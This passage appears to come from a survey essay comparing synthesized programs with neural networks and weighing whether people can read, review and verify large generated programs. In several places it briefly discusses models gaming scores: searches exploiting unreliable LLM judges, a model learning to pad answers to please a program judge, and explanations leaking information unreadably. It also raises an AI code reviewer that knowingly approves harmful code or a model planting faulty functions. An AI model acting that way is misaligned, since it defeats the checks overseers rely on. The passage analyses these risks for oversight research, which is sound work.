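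Language models that reason in prose can work on problems that don't provide a score for every step. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) gives several examples alongside FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. The computer scientist Donald Knuth used Claude Opus 4.6 to find an explicit formula that solves a longstanding open problem about decomposing a graph into cycles. David Woodruff and colleagues used Deep Think on problems in theoretical computer science and physics. Google DeepMind's Aletheia produced several mathematical papers with minimal human intervention.

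Evolving programs is therefore only one way for AI to do new mathematics, and it is better suited to finding examples than to explaining why something is true. Georgiev and colleagues say AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that require a deep new insight. A proof can also be more informative than a program. The program for the three-dimensional grid showed which points to choose, but Deep Think's proof explained why they contain a line in every direction.

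### Tasks that a computer can't score

*EvoMaestro* (2026) gives two conditions for evolutionary program search: the solution must be an executable program, and a computer must be able to evaluate it with a sufficiently reliable measure. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because a program can construct almost anything. The second rules out many open-ended tasks, such as giving good advice or writing a persuasive speech, unless someone finds a substitute for such a measure.

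Finding a good score can be hard even for experts. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but most of their problems already had a quantity to maximize or minimize. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that other experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scores needed to guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In effect, they worked out what they wanted as the search results revealed requirements they had left out.

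A language model could act as the judge instead. AlphaEvolve already allows this for qualities that are hard to measure, such as the simplicity of a program, which might be a practical way to make evolved code more readable. But a search puts far more pressure on a judge than ordinary use does. Suppose a judge gives top marks to only one bad program in 1,000. If the search tries 5,000 bad programs, the chance that at least one gets top marks is

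$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

and the search keeps whatever scores highest. The real problem may be worse, because the language model sees which programs scored well and can imitate them, and Georgiev and colleagues did find searches exploiting unreliable calls to cheap language models.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve show that language models can propose excellent programs when an accurate test rejects the bad ones. They are therefore weak evidence about tasks that a computer can't score, such as giving advice or writing speeches. A judge for those tasks would have to remain accurate on thousands of candidates selected for scoring well with it, and none of these experiments tested such a judge.

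## Synthesized programs compared with neural networks in vision, control and language

The programs in the previous sections mostly worked on exact symbols and numbers. Photographs and ordinary sentences are messier, and many of the concepts people apply to them, such as "flower" or "polite", have no exact definition. Neural networks do best on this kind of input, so it is a hard test for synthesized programs.

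Synthesized programs can match neural networks at vision tasks more easily when more of the perception has already been done. According to Chaudhuri, the program from the first section that labels "sniffing" in videos of mice had an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a neural network. Its inputs were measurements such as the distance between two mice, rather than the video itself.

### A flower detector made of parts

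Segerie and Gédéon built a small image classifier as a first test of constructability, their plan for AI systems written in reviewable code. The classifier had to recognize one kind of flower from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They divided the flower into a head, leaves and a stem, and the head into petals and a central disk. Then they trained a tiny network to detect each part and combined the results.

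The composed classifier was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network with three layers and 1,000 parameters scored 92%. The composed classifier was also larger, with 1,920 parameters in its leaf and stem detectors alone.

Dividing the task made the classifier easier to repair. Segerie and Gédéon could see that the petal detector worked on one image and the disk detector didn't, and could swap in a petal detector from a different training run without a noticeable loss of accuracy. But the parts were themselves neural networks, so a person can read that a flower head consists of petals and a disk, but not how the classifier recognizes a petal. People also had to sort the training images of the parts by hand, because the AI models that Segerie and Gédéon tried were too unreliable.

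### Programs that call vision models

Other researchers left perception to large neural networks and synthesized only the code that connects them. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, asked how many muffins each child in a photograph could have for it to be fair. A language model wrote a program for the question, here slightly simplified:

```
muffins = image.find("muffin")
kids    = image.find("kid")
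return len(muffins) // len(kids)
```

The photograph shows eight muffins and two children, so the answer is 4. Anyone who knows Python can check the reasoning and notice, for example, that `//` rounds down, so nine muffins would also give 4. But `find` calls a neural object detector. If the detector missed one muffin, the program would return 3, and the mistake would be in the detector's output, not in the code. A person could still find it by looking at what each step returned.

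In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) made such checks easier with VisProg, a system with 20 modules. Some modules are neural, such as those that detect faces or answer questions about an image, and others are plain code for jobs like cropping and counting. VisProg displays the input and output of each step, and Gupta and Kembhavi used these displays to work out why about 100 examples of each task succeeded or failed. In question answering, the program itself was wrong in 16% of the examples. In a task about pairs of images, the neural module was the bigger problem, and a better one could have raised accuracy by up to 24%. In a third task, labeling people and objects, users looked at the displays and reworded their instructions, for example from "CEO of IBM" to "most recent CEO of IBM". Such changes raised the score from 63.7 to 75.7.

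The table gives the systems' original scores, which are now mainly of historical interest. VisProg used only a sample of the GQA questions, so the first two rows are not comparable with each other.

| Task | Program calling networks | Best network not trained on the task | Best network trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images (GQA), VisProg | 50.5 | 47.8 | Not reported |
| Questions about images (GQA), ViperGPT | 48.1 | 44.7 | 72.1 |
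| Finding a described object (RefCOCO), ViperGPT | 72.0 | 58.6 | 94.0 |
| Statements about pairs of images (NLVR), VisProg | 62.4 | Not reported | 76.3 |

Programs improved the results of general-purpose networks, but networks trained for a particular task did much better. The approach remains niche. *From Structure to Synergy* (2026), a survey of vision-language models, mentions only a few systems that perceive by running generated programs.

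### Searching for a visual rule

VisProg and ViperGPT start from a question or an instruction. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, instead gave their system a few images that fit an unstated rule and a few that didn't. A vision-language model lists the objects, properties and actions it finds and describes every image in those terms. An ordinary program search then looks for a rule that separates the two groups. In one case it found

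```
exists_property(get_objects(image), round)
```

which is true if the image contains something round. The same model, when asked for the rule directly, proposed one about "abundance" and misclassified a test image.

For five open models, the program search raised average accuracy by 5.5 to 13.5 percentage points over direct prompting. On photographs with logically complex rules, GPT-5 scored 78.5% when it reasoned at length. Its non-reasoning version scored 81.8% with the search and used less than a sixth as many tokens. A version that combined some reasoning with the search scored 84.3%. These are single runs on ten rules, so a difference of three points could easily be due to chance.

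Direct prompting did better than the search for two of the five open models on Bongard-OpenWorld, a set of photographs with many wrong labels. Prompting tended to produce loose rules that allowed for the errors, whereas the search found exact rules that fitted the wrong labels and failed on new images. Exact fitting makes sense for ARC puzzles, where every demonstration is correct. With noisy data, a search should be able to keep a simple rule and accept a few exceptions, as the description-length formula allows. Wüst and colleagues' system instead ranks programs by accuracy and uses their probability only to break ties.

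The main advantage of a synthesized program may be that people can correct it. Wüst and colleagues noticed that some rules relied on the colors red and gold, which happened to be common in the example images. They deleted both words from the system's vocabulary, and accuracy on new images rose by 13.3%. Someone still has to notice that a color is irrelevant, but removing it is easier than it would be in a neural network.

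*DiSciPLE* (Mall, Phoo and colleagues, 2025) tested evolved Python programs on quantities that are difficult to describe in words. The programs estimate population density, poverty and plant biomass from satellite images and other geographic data. For population density, the best program had an error of 0.26 on familiar regions and 0.38 on new ones, compared with 0.40 and 0.45 for the best neural network. The programs could use map labels from OpenStreetMap for this task, so it tested perception less than the other two. For biomass, a network had a lower average error than the program near the training area in New England (21.2 against 24.8), but a higher one in Washington State (35.3 against 31.1). Each task had at most 4,000 training examples, which is very few for a deep network.

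Mall and colleagues also gave the available functions meaningless names and removed their descriptions. The error for population density rose from 0.26 to 0.84, worse than the 0.67 from always guessing the average. The language model that proposed the programs evidently relied on information about what each function does, such as computing a logarithm or segmenting an image. LILO's language model also did worse when its library functions had meaningless names.

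### Copying a neural driver into code

A program that controls a machine has to choose actions many times a second, and a small change to its code can turn a good run into a crash, so the score gives a search little guidance. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by using a neural network as a teacher for programs that drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator.

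1. A network learns to drive by trial and error.
2. The system records the network's actions during a lap and looks for a program that would act in nearly the same way. A template written by people limits the search to programs that switch between simple controllers.
3. The program drives a lap and gets into situations the network never encountered, such as heading for a wall. The system records what the network would do there and adds this to the examples.
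4. The system looks for a similar program that matches all the examples better, and repeats the process until the program's driving stops improving.

One resulting program sets the acceleration to

$$3.97\,(g - r_t) + 0.01\sum_{i=0}^{4}(g - r_{t-i}) + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the current engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1, $r_{t-1}$ is the previous reading, and $g$ is a target. If the engine has been running steadily at 0.38 and the target is 0.40, the result is about 0.08. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.37 to 0.38, the last term subtracts 0.49 and the result drops to about −0.41, which stops the car from speeding up too abruptly.

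The target is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the track's center line and 0.40 otherwise. Position is measured on a scale where the track's edges are at −1 and 1, so on a track 10 meters wide, 0.001 is 5 millimeters. The car will hardly ever be that close to the center, so the program probably behaves almost like a single controller with a target of 0.40. This would be hard to discover from a network's weights. This reading also fits Verma and colleagues' finding that a program with no conditions was only 0.04 seconds slower per lap on the easier of two tracks. On the harder track it was six seconds slower, so conditions were more useful there.

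The network was faster on both tracks, with laps of 0:54 and 1:50 against 1:02 and 2:39 for the program. Without the network as a teacher, the search found a program that took over two minutes to lap the easier track, and none that finished the harder one. But the program completed all four tracks it had not trained on, while the network crashed on every one. The program also coped better with faulty sensors. When the readings for engine speed and track position failed half the time, it drove nearly two kilometers on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove 21 meters.

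Verma and colleagues could also prove properties of the program, for instance that a nearly constant engine speed never leads to a sudden jump in acceleration. In a follow-up, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a similar proof took half a second. Such proofs cover only the stated property, so they don't show that the car will stay on the road.

Code can also put limits on a network that nobody can interpret. Chaudhuri describes controllers of the form "if the situation is dangerous, use this simple rule, otherwise use the network". To verify one, researchers assume that the network might do anything and prove that the whole controller is still safe. The proof works only if the condition detects danger early enough for the simple rule to prevent an accident.

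All these controllers had an easier job than a human driver in that they didn't have to interpret a view of the road. Verma and colleagues' program got numbers from 29 sensors, and they left camera images to future work.

### Whether programs really transfer better

Verma and colleagues' results on unfamiliar tracks helped establish the idea that programs cope better than networks with new conditions. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected a simpler explanation, which was that the program drove more slowly. They trained new networks with the reward

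$$V\left(\beta\cos\theta - |\sin\theta| - |d|\right)$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ is the distance from the center line. If the car points straight along the track, this is $V(\beta - |d|)$. With the original value of $\beta = 1$, and the edges of the track at a distance of 1, driving faster always earns more. With $\beta = 0.5$, it costs points as soon as the car is more than halfway to the edge.

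The cautious networks transferred well to unfamiliar tracks. Of the 13 that learned to finish the easier training track, about 70 to 75% finished each of two unfamiliar tracks. All four that learned the harder training track finished both of the unfamiliar tracks paired with it. On one of these, they averaged 2:46 per lap, faster than the program's 3:19. However, more than half of the training runs never produced a network that could finish its own training track.

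Rajabpour and colleagues found something similar in the grid world Karel, with agents that trained on grids of at most 12×12 cells and were then tested on the same tasks on 100×100 grids. In earlier research, programs had transferred to the large grids much better than networks, but one type of network took the whole grid as input, whereas the programs could check only the cells around the agent. When the researchers gave a simple network only the nearby cells and its own last action, it got perfect scores on four of the five tasks on the large grids, compared with two for the programs. With so little information, a network can learn a strategy like following the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size.

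In a third test, cars had to leave parking spaces tighter than those in training. Two of 30 programs and none of 15 networks succeeded from all 100 starting positions. Neither approach was reliable, though, and the networks had a slightly higher average success rate (18% against 16%).

These results suggest that the earlier advantage came largely from restricting what the driver could do or observe. Writing the policy in a small language is one way to do this, but researchers can restrict a network too. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better on tasks that require a data structure such as a queue. They showed this with a maze that has too few walls to solve by following them. FunSearch produced breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, which works on a maze of any size, while a network with memory mostly failed even on the small training mazes.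 The comparison is not entirely fair, because breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, and the language model behind FunSearch had surely seen this textbook algorithm in training.

Noisy real-world records provide better evidence of transfer. *EVIL* (Berghaus, 2026) used evolutionary search to write short Python programs that predict events such as taxi rides or purchases. One program counts how often each kind of event follows every other kind and combines these counts with typical waiting times. The search used data with at most 22 kinds of event, but on hospital records with 75 kinds, the program predicted the next kind correctly 87.8% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the best of five networks trained on those records. It could handle the extra kinds because it makes new counts for each dataset, whereas such networks usually have a fixed number of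 outputs. A version evolved only on artificial data scored 83.1%, below all five networks, so the advantage depended on realistic examples during the search.

The search took about 15 minutes and cost less than a dollar. In one test, the program ran in five seconds on one processor core, while a pretrained network took 16 minutes on an expensive graphics card. Results on longer forecasts were mixed. The program matched or beat the networks on taxi rides, for example, but did worse on Amazon reviews by one of the two measures.

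### Skills and rewards written as code

For tasks that take much longer than a lap, Segerie and Gédéon point to the Minecraft agent Voyager. A language model writes a function for each new skill and adds it to a library for reuse. People can read the functions to see what the agent can do. Segerie and Gédéon consider Voyager very close to what they propose, but they would complete and check the whole library before letting the agent act, and delete dangerous skills such as fighting humans.

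Voyager needs a language model throughout the game to write new skills, so it is not a program that competes with a neural network. Readers can see in its library what the agent has learned to do, but they can't predict from it what the agent will do next.

Code can also define a goal while a network learns the behavior. Researchers spent two hours writing a formula to reward a simulated robot for doing a backflip. The robot succeeded, but less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human judgments of which attempts looked better. Segerie and Gédéon contrast this with Eureka, a later system in which a language model writes and improves reward formulas. Its formulas were short and outperformed those written by human experts. This is encouraging for concepts that are hard to define, like an elegant backflip. But reading a formula shows what the training rewarded, which may differ from what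 the trained robot does.

### Replacing a language model with code

People were writing language software by hand long before today's language models. Segerie and Gédéon cite IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 after about 100 person-years of work, and LanguageTool, a grammar checker that began in 2003. Both do narrow jobs. The judgments that people make in ordinary conversation are much harder to write down. Here is a simple program to decide whether a reply is polite:

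```
score = 0
for phrase in ["please", "thank you", "sorry"]:
    score = score + reply.count(phrase)
for phrase in ["stupid", "shut up"]:
    score = score - reply.count(phrase)
```

The reply "thank you for finally reading my email, please try to keep up" scores 2, while "happy to help!" scores 0. Subtracting points for "thank you for finally" would also penalize a grateful student's "thank you for finally making this clear". Whether the phrase is sarcastic depends on who is writing to whom and what happened before, so every new rule needs exceptions, which need further exceptions.

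Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, nevertheless tried to replace a language model with code for one such task, choosing the better of two replies to a question. They asked GPT-4o to write its own criteria as Python functions. The resulting programs count words like "therefore" and "however", measure paragraph length, calculate readability scores and search for biased keywords. Some programs that check facts or safety call small neural networks. Each program is crude, but a weighted vote combines them, and its accuracy on one dataset rose from about 59% with three programs to 82% with 52.

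The programs had particular trouble with the kind of judgment that politeness requires. When Huang and colleagues trained a small model on the programs' verdicts, its performance on safety questions fell by 2.7%. They took this to mean that synthesized rules may not generalize well to emotional content.

*Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) describes a stronger version. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs, and the system kept fewer than 20 for each of five datasets. On average, the selected programs chose the better reply 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 50% for guessing. They were about as accurate as an open language model with 13 billion parameters and 47 times as fast. When they passed difficult cases to a seven-billion-parameter model, the combination was more accurate than that model alone and nearly three times as fast.

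This is a surprisingly good result for code that mostly measures the surface of a text, but it also shows that a readable program can still reward the wrong things. Anyone can see that a program gives points for the word "therefore", which tends to occur in better replies but doesn't make them better. A language model trained to score well with such a program could learn to add "therefore" to bad answers. Choosing between two finished replies is also much easier than writing one, which a program would have to do to replace an assistant.

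Simple methods can be enough when the words carry most of the information. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, 2026) compared language models with Naive Bayes, a decades-old method that classifies a text by how often each of its words occurs in each category. Given enough labeled examples, Naive Bayes sorted news articles by topic with 89.1% accuracy. A language model with 27 billion parameters scored 89.0% without any examples, and one with 397 billion scored 84.8%. A language model was more accurate at telling praise from criticism in Amazon reviews, scoring 98.0% to Naive Bayes's 88.2%, but its training data may have included many of those reviews. On less familiar texts, Naive Bayes was more accurate, scoring 81.7% to the language model's 73.0%. Naive Bayes is not program synthesis, but its results suggest that synthesized code is more likely to succeed at recognizing topics than at following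 a conversation.

Another option is to write the criteria in English and have a language model apply them. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) does this with an evolutionary search over written descriptions instead of code. A description for classifying politeness might be "the reply is condescending", which covers sarcastic thanks without a list of phrases. A person can read the description and remove it if it seems unfair. But the language model determines which replies count as condescending, just as a neural detector determines what counts as a muffin in ViperGPT.

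## How well people can read and check generated code

Most of the readable programs in the earlier experiments would fit on a page or two. General reasoning in code would probably need much larger programs, and nobody seems to have tested how well people understand a synthesized program of even 100,000 lines. The available evidence is about how programs grow during a search, how well people understand short pieces of code, and what happens when people review code that language models wrote.

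### Why evolved programs swell

In genetic programming, programs tend to keep growing long after their scores have stopped improving, which researchers call bloat. Much of the added code has no effect, such as the `+ (y - y)` in `x + (y - y)` or a branch whose condition is never true.

Useless code can survive because it protects a program from damage. Suppose a program has 20 working instructions and each of its offspring changes one instruction at random. Every change hits a working instruction, and most such changes do harm. If the program also has 80 instructions that do nothing, only one change in five hits a working instruction, and the rest don't affect the score. More of the longer program's offspring therefore survive to the next round, even though it is no better at the task. There are also far more long programs than short ones that produce any given behavior, so a search that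 moves randomly among equally good programs tends to drift toward long ones.

The simplest remedy is a limit on size. Another is to subtract a penalty for length, so that the search maximizes

$$\text{score} - c \times \text{length}$$

If the length penalty $c$ is 0.1 points per line, a 20-line addition has to raise the score by more than two points to be worth keeping. A large penalty keeps programs short but can block improvements that raise the score only once several pieces are in place, while a small one lets padding through. Butt and colleagues avoided choosing a penalty by using length only to break ties, but this does little when scores have many decimal places, because two programs will rarely tie.

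Language models write less random junk, but their programs grow too. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, mathematical programs typically grew by a third in 100 steps. If that rate held for 1,000 steps, the programs would be about 18 times their original length, though nobody has shown that it would. In Segerie and Gédéon's image project, Claude revised a diagram of visual concepts after each training image. In one part of the diagram, a construction company's details and safety warnings indicate a posted sign, which indicates a temporary fence. The diagram grew in proportion to the number of images, but Segerie and Gédéon think Claude could probably reorganize it every so often without losing anything important.

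Removing useless code from a finished program can be hard. Any programmer can delete `y - y`, but no procedure can decide for every program whether a given line will ever affect the output. A line that never ran in a million tests may be useless, or it may handle a rare emergency. Deleting it and checking that the score stays the same doesn't show which. Someone looking for hidden harmful behavior therefore can't skip code that seems to do nothing.

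### What Stockfish's line count leaves out

The chess engine Stockfish is the best-known program that improved without getting longer. Its code stayed at about 14,000 lines up to version 10 while its rating climbed. To keep the code short, its developers accept a proposed deletion if the engine doesn't get noticeably weaker in thousands of test games run on volunteers' computers.

A line count is still an incomplete measure of how easily people can check code. Many of Stockfish's lines contain numbers, such as the value of a knight on a particular square, which the developers tuned by having the engine play against itself. A reader can see these numbers but not the games that justify them. The constants in FunSearch's bin-packing function pose a similar problem.

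The count also stops in 2018, two years before the developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. The first layer of that network connected 41,024 inputs to 256 units, which takes

$$41{,}024 \times 256 \approx 10.5 \text{ million}$$

weights, or about 750 for each line of the old program. In 2024 the developers removed the handwritten evaluation altogether. The code for running such a network is short, so someone who counted only lines would hardly notice that the engine's judgment of positions had moved into weights that nobody can read.

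Stockfish is good evidence that a program can improve for ten years without growing, if people write it and test every deletion. But the developers dropped the readable code for judging positions once a small neural network could do it better.

### Experiments with human readers

Controlled comparisons of human-written and machine-made code are rare. In the 2012 paper *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, Zachary Fry, Bryan Landau and Westley Weimer tested how well more than 150 people understood the behavior of code changed by 40 patches for 32 real bugs. Machine-generated patches were slightly harder to maintain than human ones, but easier when they came with automatic documentation of what they changed. This is encouraging for Juliano's labeling problem, although a patch usually changes only a few lines of a program that people wrote.

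Names also make a measurable difference. In 2017, Johannes Hofmeister, Janet Siegmund and Daniel Holt had 72 professional programmers look for defects in short pieces of C# code. The programmers were on average 19% faster when variable names were full words than when they were single letters or abbreviations. This effect is useful but fairly small, which suggests that experienced readers can work out a lot from short code itself. The language model in LILO also did better with named functions in two of three domains.

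The largest experiments on the effect of size used simple formulas instead of programs. In a series of tests reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its answers. People predicted the model's answers best when they could see a formula with two inputs. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. If eight inputs are enough to cause this, showing people a long program may not help them catch its errors, though the participants were not programmers and had only a short time with each apartment.

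Developers who work with a language model may never read the code closely. Gavran writes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) that AI agents leave a gap in people's understanding of the programs the agents write. An experiment from January 2026 gives some idea of the gap's size. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 mostly junior engineers write two small programs with a Python library that was new to them. The half who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz right afterwards, and the other half averaged 67%. The difference was largest on questions about debugging. Engineers with the assistant finished only about two minutes faster on average, which could easily be due to chance.

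Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole job generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations or put conceptual questions to it scored 65% or more. These groups were small and people chose their own way of working, so the stronger engineers may simply have asked more questions. The quiz also tested knowledge of the library more than understanding of one program. Still, the programs were short and their nominal authors had finished them minutes earlier, so the conditions for understanding them were about as good as could be expected.

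### Scoring a program's interpretability automatically

Studies with programmers are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for an automatic substitute. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a score called LINT, which works like a game of telephone:

1. A language model reads a program and explains it in plain English, without programming terms or a line-by-line account.
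2. A second copy of the model checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon.
3. A third copy reads only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to write the program again.
4. The score is how closely the new program's behavior matches the original's, using the best of five attempts.

Without the rule against line-by-line accounts, a neural network could get a perfect score, because the first model could list the weights for the third to copy.

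Bashir and colleagues tried LINT with GPT-4 on ten C programs for ordinary jobs such as sorting and calculating factorials. All ten scored 1.0. Programs for the same jobs from a contest for the most incomprehensible C code all scored 0.

A second experiment, more relevant to bloat, used 20 synthesized programs for playing MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and attack. Bashir and colleagues added lines that didn't change what the programs did, and measured how often the original and the reconstruction chose the same action.

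| | No added lines | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized programs (0, 10 and 23 lines added) | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Human-written Java programs (0, 38 and 71 lines added) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The 0.732 is no better than the agreement between the original and a program picked at random from the other 19, which was 0.733. Agreement is this high because most actions in the game are routine. With 23 useless lines, the explanation was therefore no more useful than a description of another program from the same search. The one program that Bashir and colleagues print in full has ten lines, so 23 more would more than triple its length. Bloat of that size is common in genetic programming.

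Human-written programs held up better, even with 71 added lines. This may be because people wrote them more clearly, but GPT-4 had also seen a lot of Java and probably very little of the small language used for the synthesized programs. Bashir and colleagues list this unfamiliarity as a weakness of the score, along with the opposite problem that a language model may know more about strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the program.

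A high score can also hide a misreading. In the ten-line program, the instruction to train workers sits inside an extra loop, which gives it priority over everything else. The explanation doesn't mention this, and the reconstructed program lacks the extra loop. The reconstruction still scored perfectly because at the start of a game the player can't afford anything that would compete with training workers. If the prices changed, a reader who relied on the explanation would wrongly predict what the original program does.

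Bashir and colleagues still regard studies with people as the gold standard, and they advise against using LINT as a search objective. Such a search might produce programs whose explanations pass information to the third model in a form people can't understand. The score may be most useful for comparing two versions of a synthesizer, or for plotting how quickly explanations fail as programs grow. The second experiment would cost very little with today's language models, which could also handle far longer programs than GPT-4 could.

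### How often maintainers would accept AI-written changes

Open-source maintainers decide which changes go into a project and have to maintain what they accept, so their decisions are a practical test of whether generated code fits into a large program that people understand. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects to judge 296 changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025 as if they were real submissions. The maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of these. Such judgments are evidently noisy, so METR reports the AI results relative to the human ones. By that measure, maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

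Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a more recent and harder test. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, which included writing detailed grading criteria for changes to their own projects. Some criteria cover unstated expectations. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one place, the model should notice the same bug in neighboring code. Others concern readability more directly, such as following the project's conventions and using its existing functions instead of writing new ones.

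Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), at 49.1%. A change gets zero if it fails any criterion marked as blocking, and otherwise gets a weighted average of how well it meets all the criteria, so the score is not the percentage of changes that maintainers would accept. A model could score about 49% by writing perfect changes half the time and unacceptable ones otherwise, or by passing every blocking criterion on 70% of its changes and averaging 70% on those. At least 49.1% of Fable's changes must have passed every blocking criterion, because no change can score more than 100%, but the true figure may be considerably higher.

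Scores fell when the tasks got larger. A correct solution in version 2.0 of the benchmark changes 89% more lines than one in version 1.1, and the projects are 25% larger. Claude Opus 5.5's score dropped from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Grok 4.7's from 47.6% to 28.6%. The criteria also became stricter, so it's unclear how much of the drop is due to size. Cognition could find out by grading small and large tasks with the same number of criteria.

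A maintainer's approval of a change doesn't prove that they understood it either. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and audits often found rare cases that the original change had missed. One accepted change contained a security hole.

### The cost of reading 100 million lines

The earlier estimate of 14 years to read a program of 100 million lines assumed one line a second, which nobody can manage with any care. Inspectors of important software often manage around 200 lines an hour. In a study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, published by Jason Cohen in 2006, reviewers who went faster than about 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects than average. At 200 lines an hour,

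$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{200} = 500{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

or 250 working years of 2,000 hours each.

A large AI developer could easily afford to have people read the code. The work would take 250 people a year, which at $100 an hour would cost $50 million. If a tenth of the code changed every year, 25 people could keep up with the changes.

Each of the 250 readers would know only 400,000 lines. If they divided the program at random, two functions that depend on each other would go to the same reader only once in 250 times, so nearly all interactions would be between code read by different people. Each reader might approve their own part even if the program as a whole did something harmful.

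Modules help with this problem. Suppose the program consists of 1,000 modules of 100,000 lines, and each has a 1,000-line description of the operations other modules can call. Checking a module that uses 20 others means reading that module and 20 descriptions, or 120,000 lines, which takes about 600 hours. The total work rises slightly, to 600,000 hours, but nobody has to know the whole program. This fails if modules affect each other in ways the descriptions leave out, for instance by changing the same stored data. Wei Dai's prediction of superintelligent spaghetti code is, in effect, that large learned programs will be full of such connections. None of the experiments above used programs large enough to test this.

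Tests can confirm that a module matches its description, at least in the cases they cover. Segerie and Gédéon want one language model to write the tests and another, trained by trial and error, to look for weaknesses in them. But at SQLite's ratio of tests to code, reading the tests at 200 lines an hour would take almost 150,000 working years, so people would have to trust tests they hadn't read.

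### What trust in an AI reviewer rests on

AI reviewers could reduce the reading far more than modules or tests could. If a reviewer flagged 1% of the lines as suspicious and people read only those, 250 working years of reading would shrink to two and a half.

There is good evidence that code flagged by an AI reviewer deserves attention. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms confirmed 1,726 (90.8%) of the 1,900 they checked. By late May 2026, nobody outside Anthropic had looked at the other 21,119, and the projects had fixed only 97 vulnerabilities. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to do the checking, so even reading only the flagged code can be too much work.

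The 90.8% figure also doesn't measure how many bugs Mythos missed, and those matter more if people stop reading the rest of the code. Logic bugs are a particular concern, because the program runs normally but breaks a rule that nobody wrote down. For example, a shop's software might accept the same discount code twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. However, a reviewer can only find a broken rule if it can infer what the rule was, which is easier for a shop's software than for a program that reasons in ways nobody has seen before.

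One way to estimate what a reviewer misses is to have people read a random sample of the code it approved. At 20 lines per function, the program has five million functions. Suppose people read 3,000 approved functions, which takes 300 hours, and find nothing wrong. If a proportion $p$ of the approved functions were faulty, the chance of this would be

$$(1 - p)^{3000}$$

which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.1%. The readers can then be fairly confident that no more than one function in 1,000 is faulty. This still allows about 5,000 faulty functions in the whole program. Sampling is also nearly useless against a single function that someone, or some model, planted on purpose, since the chance that the sample includes it is 0.06%.

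A second AI reviewer would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If each reviewer missed 10% of bugs independently, only 1% would get past both, but two copies of the same model might miss the same 10%. Auditors could measure the overlap by planting bugs and recording which ones each reviewer misses, although planted bugs may be easier to spot than natural ones. The hardest case is a reviewer that recognizes harmful code and approves it anyway. Segerie and Gédéon would confine the coding model to the laboratory, and an equally capable reviewer would probably need the same precautions. To the extent that people rely on the reviewer's approval, their trust in the readable program depends on a neural network they can't read.

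### Machine-checked proof as a substitute for reading

A proof could remove much of this dependence, because a small, well-tested program can check it no matter who wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would therefore rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Such proofs have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which Claude wrote in a project lasting a few weeks. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts their length at a billion lines, which would take 2,500 working years to read at 200 lines an hour, but nobody has to read them. They show that 239 test programs built from the libraries will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes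 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They assume that each program runs in a single thread on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They don't show that the libraries give right answers, so a sorting function that returned a list in the wrong order could pass. People still have to read the statement of what was proved and the model of the machine, and Keles warns that a mistake in either can undermine the whole proof. They don't have to trust the compiler, because the proofs are about the compiled programs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, takes the same approach with an ordinary Linux program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof 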